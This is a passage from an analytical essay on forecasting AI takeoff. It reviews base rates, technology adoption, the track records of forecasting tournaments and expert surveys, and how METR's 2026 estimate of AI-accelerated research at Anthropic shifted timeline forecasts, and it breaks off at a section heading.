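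Mathematicians solved at most 31 of these problems in 34 years, or at most 0.91 a year. At 0.91 a year, 32 solutions represent 35 years of progress, so the jump is at least 34 years, which AI Impacts would call moderate. It would be large only if mathematicians had solved ten or fewer of these problems since 1992. If the forecaster uses the record year's rate instead, 32 solutions represent eight years of progress and the jump is only 7.5 years, too small to count. The average is the better choice because the method compares progress with its trend.

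Steady improvement in AI can produce a sudden jump in the number of problems solved. Suppose the top 100 problems are spread evenly across a range of difficulty that a steadily improving AI takes 18 months to cross. AI solves none of them until it reaches the easiest, then solves about a third within six months. It should solve most of the others during the following year. If ability had instead jumped once and then returned to its old pace of improvement, solutions would become much rarer after the first wave.

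Tests of mathematical ability fit the threshold account better. In March 2026, before the wave, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50 percent on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems with known solutions, and 38 percent on the fourth, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In October, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, reported that the ProofCouncil system had solved nine of ten problems, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the model ProofCouncil uses, had solved seven on its own. In the previous batch, the ProofCouncil system and OpenAI's entry had each solved two fewer. The improvement is modest, but a system that solves nine of ten problems has little room to show a larger one.

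However, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on three of four measures of general capability around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change.

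Companies also attempted far more problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and released papers on 372 of them in October. The model fully solved 63 percent of the 372, or about 6 percent of the problems it tried, and solved special cases of many others. A typical result took about three hours of computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. At this scale even a low success rate produces hundreds of solutions, and releasing them together makes the change look more sudden.

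The results don't seem to come mainly from a search for easy counterexamples. Only 21 percent of OpenAI's results were counterexamples. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

Lists of solved problems gave less warning than the tests did. On a website of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, 111 changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, according to Quanta Magazine (2026), but mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), published in August, found that AI had helped solve three problems from five other well-known lists that year, and called this weak evidence of acceleration. Like someone tracking only the fastest Atlantic crossings, a forecaster who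 tracked only solutions to famous problems would have noticed the change late.

Progress in mathematics may also be a poor guide to progress in AI research. METR found that the discovery of software vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, reported 39 in the first seven months of 2026, compared with six in all of 2025. But METR found no clear acceleration in seven records of algorithmic efficiency, including the time needed to train a small language model, which is much closer to AI research. METR suggests that AI companies may be keeping efficiency improvements secret, and its data end before the autumn's results in mathematics. For estimating an acceleration factor in AI research, the efficiency records are more relevant than the solved mathematics problems, but they cover only what companies and hobbyists make public.

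### How long ambitious inventions take

Davidson used past inventions to estimate when AI will arrive. His *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021) concerns AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a person. It deliberately ignores how capable current systems are and relies on how long researchers have tried without success. It generalizes the rule of succession:

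chance of success in the next trial = 1 ÷ (1/*p* + *n*)

*n* is the number of failed trials so far and *p* is the probability that the first trial would have succeeded. Over the next *m* trials, the chance of at least one success is:

*m* ÷ (1/*p* + *n* + *m* − 1)

The forecaster has to choose when the attempts began, what counts as a trial, the value of *p*, and how quickly failures should lower the estimate (these formulas use a standard value for the last). The ordinary rule of succession sets *p* at one half, which would have given AI researchers an even chance of succeeding in their first year. Davidson chose much lower values after looking at other ambitious goals. One of his reference classes was well-known mathematical conjectures. AI Impacts estimates that mathematicians resolve half of these within about 117 years, which is roughly a 1 in 170 chance each year.

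Suppose the attempts began in 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field, and each year is one trial. With *p* at 1 in 300, Davidson's central value, the chance of success between 2020 and 2036 is 16 ÷ (300 + 64 + 15), or 4.2 percent. The chance is 8.9 percent with *p* at 1 in 100 and about 20 percent with *p* at 1 in 2. Davidson's overall estimate was about 8 percent, partly because he also tried counting growth in research effort and computing power as trials.

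By the end of 2026 there are 70 failed years and ten left until 2036, so the same calculation gives 10 ÷ (300 + 70 + 9), or 2.6 percent. The estimate fell over six years in which AI went from doing poorly at school mathematics to proving famous conjectures, because the method counts each of those years only as another failure. A forecaster can correct for this with Bayes' rule, but raising 2.6 percent to even odds requires a likelihood ratio of about 37. Sarma and colleagues report that the central estimates from prediction markets and models based on computing power fall in the 2030s, which means many forecasters have made an adjustment of about this size.

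The record of mathematical conjectures has changed too. If problems continued to be solved at the rate of 32 in 100 every six months, half would be solved in 11 months instead of 117 years. The comparison is rough because djbinder and AI Impacts used different lists, but the gap is too large for the choice of list to explain most of it.

Even an up-to-date version of the method would not forecast takeoff speed, because it gives the same chance of success by 2036 whether AI takes a month or 20 years to go from performing 20 percent of cognitive tasks to performing all of them.

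### How long people take to use an invention

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and adopting those products. Organizations have to change how they work before they benefit much, and they are rightly cautious where mistakes are dangerous.

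Electricity took a long time to produce large gains in factories because the factories had to change. Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) describes how owners first replaced the central steam engine with electric motors but kept the shafts and belts that drove the machines. The gains came after they gave machines their own motors and rearranged the factory around the work. Electric motors supplied about 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and about half by 1920.

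If adoption follows an S-shaped curve, that means the log odds of adoption rise by 0.14 a year. At that rate, a use of AI that starts Davidson's three-year takeoff at 5 percent adoption would reach only about 7 percent by the time AI can do every cognitive task.

AI has so far spread faster than electricity did. Surveys by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis in 2025, found that the share of American adults under 65 who used generative AI rose from 45 to 55 percent in the year to August 2025. The share of working hours in which people used it rose from 4.1 percent in November 2024 to 5.7 percent nine months later. On the same scale, that is a rise of 0.46 a year, more than three times electricity's pace, although this figure rests on a single short interval. Many people had tried AI but few relied on it for much of their work, which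 partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor.

Revenue has grown even faster. OpenAI reports that its annualized revenue rose from about $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, and Anthropic reports that its annualized revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $14 billion in February 2026. The two latest figures add up to about 0.03 percent of world output, too little to affect economic growth noticeably.

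AI researchers also expect a long delay between ability and use. In a 2023 survey cited by Sarma and colleagues, their median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Some of this 69-year gap may come from how the questions were worded, since wording alone can move answers by 10 to 15 years.

Software vulnerabilities show a similar difference over months. METR quotes figures from the security company VulnCheck for the first half of 2026, when the number of reported vulnerabilities rose 45 percent from the previous six months but the number attackers were known to have exploited rose only 10 percent. Exploitation can come months or years after a report, so the second figure may still rise.

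Slow adoption matters mainly for Christiano's output-based measure of takeoff, because an AI company can use a new system in its own research without waiting for customers to reorganize or regulators to approve it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the outside world also limits invention, because some abilities improve only with practice in real conditions. Self-driving cars took decades partly because developers had to collect experience on the road without endangering people. The need for such practice would slow a takeoff defined by all cognitive tasks more than one defined by AI research, where computers can run many of the experiments.

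## How forecasts of AI progress have scored

Several groups have collected forecasts of AI progress and compared them with what happened. The typical forecaster underestimated progress on most measures of AI capability. None of these forecasts covers a takeoff, but they are about AI, unlike most questions in the geopolitical tournaments.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes the 169 participants as 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The rules rewarded accurate forecasts and also explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants last changed their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

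By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute's summary, gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened on four AI benchmarks:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
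| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

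Individual forecasters did not beat a no-change forecast or trend extrapolation. The institute explains that many questions were about rare events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly. The no-change forecast must have done well on those questions, since it would have done badly on benchmarks where scores rose sharply. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change forecast, but none that it beat trend extrapolation.

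The institute also hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term views to trust. It found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100, so a forecaster can't settle the dispute over takeoff by adopting the views of whoever scored best.

### The expert panel

In 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports the second round, which 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered. The experts included computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy think tank staff.

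In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert expected AI to assist with 18 percent of US working hours and use 7 percent of US electricity by 2030. Most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what AI company leaders were predicting.

Actual results have already passed, or nearly passed, several of the panel's forecasts. The figures below for working hours and revenue come from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd is a member of the panel and reviewed his own forecasts as well as other people's.

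| Question | Typical forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on hard LiveCodeBench Pro programming problems by the end of 2026 | 14% (experts) | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Share of work assisted by AI, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
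| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027 | 10% (experts) | Riemann hypothesis proved with AI in November 2026 |

The programming result looks worst for the panel. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five of the test's 15 problems, a score of 33 percent that the experts had not expected until 2030. A reader of *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, where the institute reported the forecasts, pointed out how few problems were involved. The four best models at the time of the survey had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones, so the number that AI could solve rose by only two.

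The forecast of task length better shows what went wrong. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, METR's latest figure for the length of tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months, almost exactly the old long-run pace of METR's main measure. Todd had forecast six hours, which implies a doubling about every four months, and in October he thought that was on track.

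Experts and superforecasters have slightly raised their forecasts of AI's impact by 2040. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the forecasts that 264 of them made in mid-2025 with those they made in April and May 2026. They used a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

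The superforecasters changed their minds more than the experts did, and they now expect some milestones sooner. Their median date for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts. For AI that outperforms most professionals at almost all non-physical work, their median date was 2047 and the experts' was 2050, counting only outcomes in which such AI arrives before 2100.

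One LEAP result comes close to a forecast of takeoff but is hard to use. The panel's report originally said that the average expert gave a 23 percent chance to "rapid" AI progress by 2030. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal showed that the question had asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. Suppose someone puts the chance of rapid progress at 23 percent, and expects 90 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20 percent if it doesn't. That person should answer 36 percent. The institute corrected the report, but at least one superforecaster had misread the question, so it is unclear which question the 23 percent answers.

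### Surveys of AI enthusiasts and researchers

People who follow AI closely did better over a single year. The 2025 AI Digest survey drew 421 respondents, most of them early in their careers and half of them expecting machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, explain that it was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. OpenAI announced its o3 reasoning model during that time. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results at the end of 2025:

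| Measure | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
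| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The respondents correctly expected large gains on every benchmark, though on FrontierMath they had some luck with timing. The median answer was about 30 percent too low among responses given before OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score from 2 to about 24 percent, and about 10 percent too high among those given afterward.

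Respondents underestimated revenue the most. The survey's outdated starting figure explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, far below the result. Respondents who gave 80 percent confidence ranges were also overconfident about revenue. Only 58 percent of those ranges contained the answer, compared with 70 to 87 percent for the benchmarks.

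People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were slightly worse at predicting benchmark results than the rest, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Surveys of AI researchers have a mixed record. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked twelve milestones that 352 experts had dated in 2016, and found six dated too early and six too late. Only one result, AI's failure to beat people at the video game Angry Birds, fell outside the experts' 90 percent ranges. In later surveys, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 in 2022 to 2047 a year later, as Sarma and colleagues report. The date moved by 13 years even though the later survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), covered 2,778 researchers.

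Almost nobody foresaw the progress in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved problem of the Millennium Prize kind, and Todd gives their median estimate as about 2054. Less than two years after the survey, Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems. Even Todd, who expected faster progress than most of the panel, had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7 percent.

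### The AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI automates coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. For each numerical prediction that can be checked, they calculate how fast events have moved compared with the story. For example, *AI 2027* predicted that OpenAI's valuation would rise from $300 billion to $500 billion in about two months. The rise took about six months, a third of the predicted pace.

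Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put the overall pace of progress at roughly 65 percent of what AI 2027 predicted. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave a range of 70 to 90 percent. The figure depends on how the graders combine the predictions. In February, averaging by category gave 58 to 66 percent, while averaging the individual predictions gave 75 percent.

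Some of the story's numbers were too low. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, compared with $18 billion in the story. Todd adds that the story gave the largest AI company $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. The story overshot most in predicting that public concern about AI would grow and that China would merge its AI projects. Public concern barely changed in the survey its authors had chosen.

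This is a good record for a story that many readers thought extreme, although its authors did the grading. It also suggests a way to correct a causal forecast by keeping the sequence of events and lengthening the time between them. At 65 percent of the predicted pace, the takeoff that the story sets in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, lasting about 18 months instead of 12. But the graded predictions all concern the period before takeoff, so they test the story's dates but provide no evidence that the takeoff itself would be slower by the same proportion.

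Lifland made a different kind of correction in 2025, to allow for mistakes he couldn't identify in the model behind the story. The model's median date for an AI that outperforms the best human coders was December 2028, and he used 2030 in his own forecast. In August 2026 he thought 2030 looked closer to the truth. He planned a smaller adjustment to the newer model because he and his colleagues had tested it more.

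### AI's own trend as a reference class

Most of these forecasters could have used recent AI progress as their reference class, but it was hard to decide which part of it to use. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a careful attempt that still failed. In January 2026, METR's main measure was about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Progress had perhaps sped up, so she raised her median forecast to 24 hours.

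In February, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. The estimate was rough, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Even at the old rate of doubling every seven months, a 12-hour time horizon in February would grow to 32 hours by December. By March, Cotra had revised her forecast for December to more than 100 hours, based partly on other evidence, such as agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler.

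Todd had made a similar compromise in early 2025, when it was unclear whether progress would stay on the faster trend since 2024 or return to the older one. He often chose a figure halfway between the two, but progress stayed on the faster trend. He forecast a FrontierMath score of 32 percent by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. AI reached 94 percent in September 2026.

A halfway forecast falls further behind each year. Suppose AI can complete five-hour tasks, and that this length doubles every seven months on the old trend and every four months on the new one:

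| | Old trend | Halfway, on a logarithmic scale | New trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one year | 16 hours | 26 hours | 40 hours |
| After two years | 54 hours | 131 hours | 320 hours |

If the new trend continues, the halfway forecast is about a third too low after one year and more than half too low after two. It is still a reasonable choice for someone who gives each trend an even chance and wants to keep the expected error small, and it would have looked good if progress had slowed. But neither trend leads to 131 hours, so reporting both paths with a probability for each, then updating the probabilities as results arrive, is more informative.

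Todd's other mistake was to think about benchmark progress in percentage points. He notes that a rise from 2 to 4 percent represents as much progress as one from 10 to 20 percent. Suppose a score rises from 5 to 15 percent in a year. Adding 10 points a year gives 35 percent two years later. If instead the odds of solving a problem keep growing at the same rate, the score reaches about 66 percent.

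These errors are poor evidence that base rates fail for AI. A forecaster who assumes that scores will stay the same, or gain the same number of points each year, is using a base rate for the wrong quantity. The AI Digest respondents expected rapid growth to continue and came close on several benchmarks. Epoch AI thinks they missed badly on Cybench partly because some of them didn't extrapolate the trend. The errors in the median LEAP expert's forecast of task length and the AI Digest forecast of revenue are instead consistent with forecasters using an outdated growth rate.

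It is easy to say afterward which trend was the right one to extrapolate. Extrapolation can also produce forecasts that are too high. The AI Digest respondents and *AI 2027* both expected scores on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, to keep rising rapidly, but scores fell short of both forecasts. Forecasters also can't learn how often such trends speed up or slow down from AI's trend alone. They need many trends, like the set AI Impacts collected.

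### A correction factor for company leaders

The leaders of AI companies expected progress too early, a smaller error than most forecasters made in the opposite direction. Todd's rule of thumb is that what the leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18 months, or one to three times as long. The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is about 1.7, so a forecast of one year becomes about 21 months.

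The best-known case is that of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months and essentially all of it in 12. A commenter on *2025 in AI predictions* thought the 90 percent forecast was probably wrong but that the true share might be high. A year after Amodei spoke, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) judged that AI might well be generating 90 percent of new lines of code. If AI reached that share only then, it took two to four times as long as he forecast, slightly worse than Todd's rule implies. However, nobody has counted all the world's code, and writing most of the lines is a smaller achievement than doing most of a programmer's work.

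The factor comes from promises about the next few months and may not hold for longer-term ones. Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 will be a larger test. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company credit for making a prediction, but calls it unlikely to come true and says it would have been better if Anthropic had also predicted some earlier milestones that people could check.

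The factor, like the record of project delays, can correct forecast dates but may not correct forecasts of how long takeoff will last. It also does not apply to forecasts from outside the companies, which have mostly needed correcting in the other direction.

### The case for the superforecasters

The superforecasters' poor results on AI come from very few questions. On the four benchmarks in the 2022 tournament, the experts gave the actual outcomes 2.2 to 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives a likelihood ratio of about 65 in favor of the experts. But that treats the questions as independent, and the same improvements in language models raised all four scores. If the four results count as one surprise, the ratio is closer to 3.

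Forecasters may also have underestimated benchmark scores more than AI's effects. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many activities at once. A high score doesn't mean that AI can automate the research. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and he considers that forecast correct. But forecasters also underestimated AI revenue, which measures what customers will pay for.

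The superforecasters' latest forecast about their own work is harder to score. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives 2028 as their median forecast for when AI will outscore them on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of forecasting ability. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI had matched them. Dominus (2026) replied in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested had reliably beaten the market price on questions taken from prediction markets, where forecasters can see that price. The best AI system and the superforecasters' median both came close to it, so their similar scores may partly reflect how closely each followed the market.

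How much to trust the superforecasters therefore depends on the measure of takeoff. Their record gives more reason to distrust their forecasts of when AI will master research tasks than their forecasts of when world output will first double over a four-year period.

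## Revising the forecast when AI research speeds up

In November 2026, METR published evidence that AI was already speeding up AI research at one leading company. Within a week, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast for a superhuman AI researcher earlier. It defines this as an AI that a company would rather keep than a team of the best human researchers working without AI. The team member with the earliest forecast had previously given even odds that one would arrive before 2029, but after the revision the whole team expected one in 2027.

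### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR gathered its evidence over eleven weeks inside Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

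The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, reproduces METR's chart of the index. In the chart, the index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterward. METR put the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one at 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

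Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later growth look too fast and would be a reason to trust the lower estimate. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would be a reason to trust the higher one.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

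Readers can't check that last claim, because Anthropic redacted the supporting evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on missing evidence. The report adds that much of the redacted material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

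Anthropic's own figures were close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of research, if AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

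### From a doubled pace to a tenfold speed-up of researchers

A doubled pace of progress implies that AI is making researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) estimated the size of this speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence. Her argument has three steps.

AI capability depends on training compute and the efficiency of the software. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to supply all the extra progress. Cotra estimates that software would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before to double the overall pace, which is correct if software had supplied between half and two-thirds of earlier progress. She widens the range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about METR's figures.

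Second, research takes compute for experiments as well as researchers' time. Cotra assumes that labor and compute combine in a Cobb–Douglas function with equal weights, so the pace of software research rises with the square root of labor. Doubling or tripling the pace therefore requires researchers to work 4 or 9 times as fast.

Third, faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. After months at the higher pace, each new improvement takes more work than it otherwise would have, so keeping up that pace requires a larger speed-up than it did at the start. Cotra estimates, with wide uncertainty, that researchers would have to do everything about ten times as fast. This helps far more than a staff ten times as large, because extra people duplicate work and have to coordinate.

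The first two steps amount to:

software pace = 1 + (overall pace − 1) ÷ software's share of earlier progress

researcher speed-up = software pace^(1 ÷ labor's weight)

These formulas make the answer very sensitive to the inputs. The table assumes that software supplied half of earlier progress and that AI caused all of the acceleration, and leaves out the third step:

| Overall pace | Software pace | Speed-up if labor's weight is ½ | Speed-up if labor's weight is ⅓ |
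|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 | 125 |

A weight of one-third corresponds to Ho and Whitfill's assumption that compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort. Using METR's estimate for all developers instead of its main estimate reduces the speed-up from 9 to about 3, so a tenfold speed-up is much less certain than a twofold one.

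Cotra notes that her figure is close to the speed-up of about 12 that Anthropic's staff informally report. With inputs this uncertain, some of the agreement may be luck. Staff reports have also been doubted before. In April 2026, when the reported figure was 4, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* compared having AI with having no AI but employees who got four hours of work done in every hour, and called a speed-up that large very unlikely. If staff exaggerated by a factor of two in April and still do, the actual speed-up now is about 6.

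### The AI Futures Project's revision

The AI Futures Project started from the part of the acceleration caused by AI. If the index is rising 1.9 times as fast as before and AI causes 80 percent of the speedup, AI alone accounts for a factor of about 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use that figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* and say it is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, although their August grading had found events running slower than in the scenario.

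Their causal model simulates many possible futures, each with different assumptions about how AI research works. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4 percent chance that AI research would speed up by a factor of 1.7 or more by November 2026. The team had felt somewhat more confident in that forecast than in earlier ones. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* had added two new ways of predicting when AI would automate coding, one using AI's effect on engineers' speed and the other using revenue.

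After METR's report, the team kept only the simulated futures that matched a factor of 1.7. It then compared the result with several simpler forecasts:

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping runs that match 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| The same, also requiring 1.2 in May 2026 | Later than February 2027 |
| AI's research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
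| Research speed-up gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Staff's reported speed-up, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Davidson's toy model | Sometime in 2027 |

The two dates for research taste depend on whether the forecaster allows for uncertainty in the parameters. The forecast from speed-up per point gives December if staff reports are accurate, and July if AI was automating almost nothing a year earlier. Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if better software alone can cause an intelligence explosion.

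In its final forecast, the team predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Individual members gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. METR's report was the largest single influence on these forecasts.

Comparing methods was useful because it showed that most of the simple extrapolations gave dates at least five months later than the filtered model did. Most of these extrapolations don't allow AI to speed up its own development further, so their dates are too late if that feedback is strong. But the forecasts are not independent, since several rely on Anthropic's own data and two use staff reports that may be too optimistic. Because their evidence overlaps, the seven dates support 2027 less strongly than they seem to.

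### Filtering and weighting

Keeping only the matching runs applies Bayes' rule as if the measurement had no error. It keeps a run with a factor of 1.7 and drops one with 1.3, even though METR would not have been surprised if the whole acceleration were only 1.3. A better method is to keep every run and weight it by how likely METR's findings would be if that run were true.

Suppose METR's report is eight times as likely if AI is speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 as it is otherwise. Kokotajlo's prior probability of 4 percent is odds of 1 to 24. Multiplying by 8 gives odds of 1 to 3, or 25 percent. Filtering in effect raises the same 4 percent to 100, though reaching even 90 percent would require a likelihood ratio of 216.

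METR's stated range gives a rough idea of the likelihood ratio. If AI causes 80 percent of the acceleration, a total between 1.3 and 3 puts AI's own contribution between about 1.2 and 2.6. If that is a 95 percent range with normally distributed errors on a logarithmic scale, METR's result is about nine times as likely when AI's true contribution is 1.7 as when it is 1.2. If METR meant an 80 percent range, the ratio is only about 2.6, which raises a probability of 4 percent to 10 percent. A ratio of 8 is therefore toward the high end for someone who has seen only the public report. METR's staff, who saw the redacted evidence, may have good reason to use a higher one.

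The choice between filtering and weighting has a large effect on the forecast. Suppose a superhuman AI researcher has a 90 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027 in the runs with high acceleration and a 15 percent chance in the rest, and the overall chance before METR's report is 18 percent. Keeping only the high-acceleration runs raises it to 90 percent, while giving each of them 8 times the weight of each other run raises it to 34 percent.

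Weighting could still give too low a figure if the model's 4 percent was a mistake. Some evidence of acceleration was already public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that about six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. He argues that anyone who made a large revision in November should have made much of it earlier. A forecaster who had raised the prior to 15 percent by October would reach 59 percent with the same ratio of 8. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, so the AI Futures Project was not the only one surprised.

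### When a surprise should lower trust in the model

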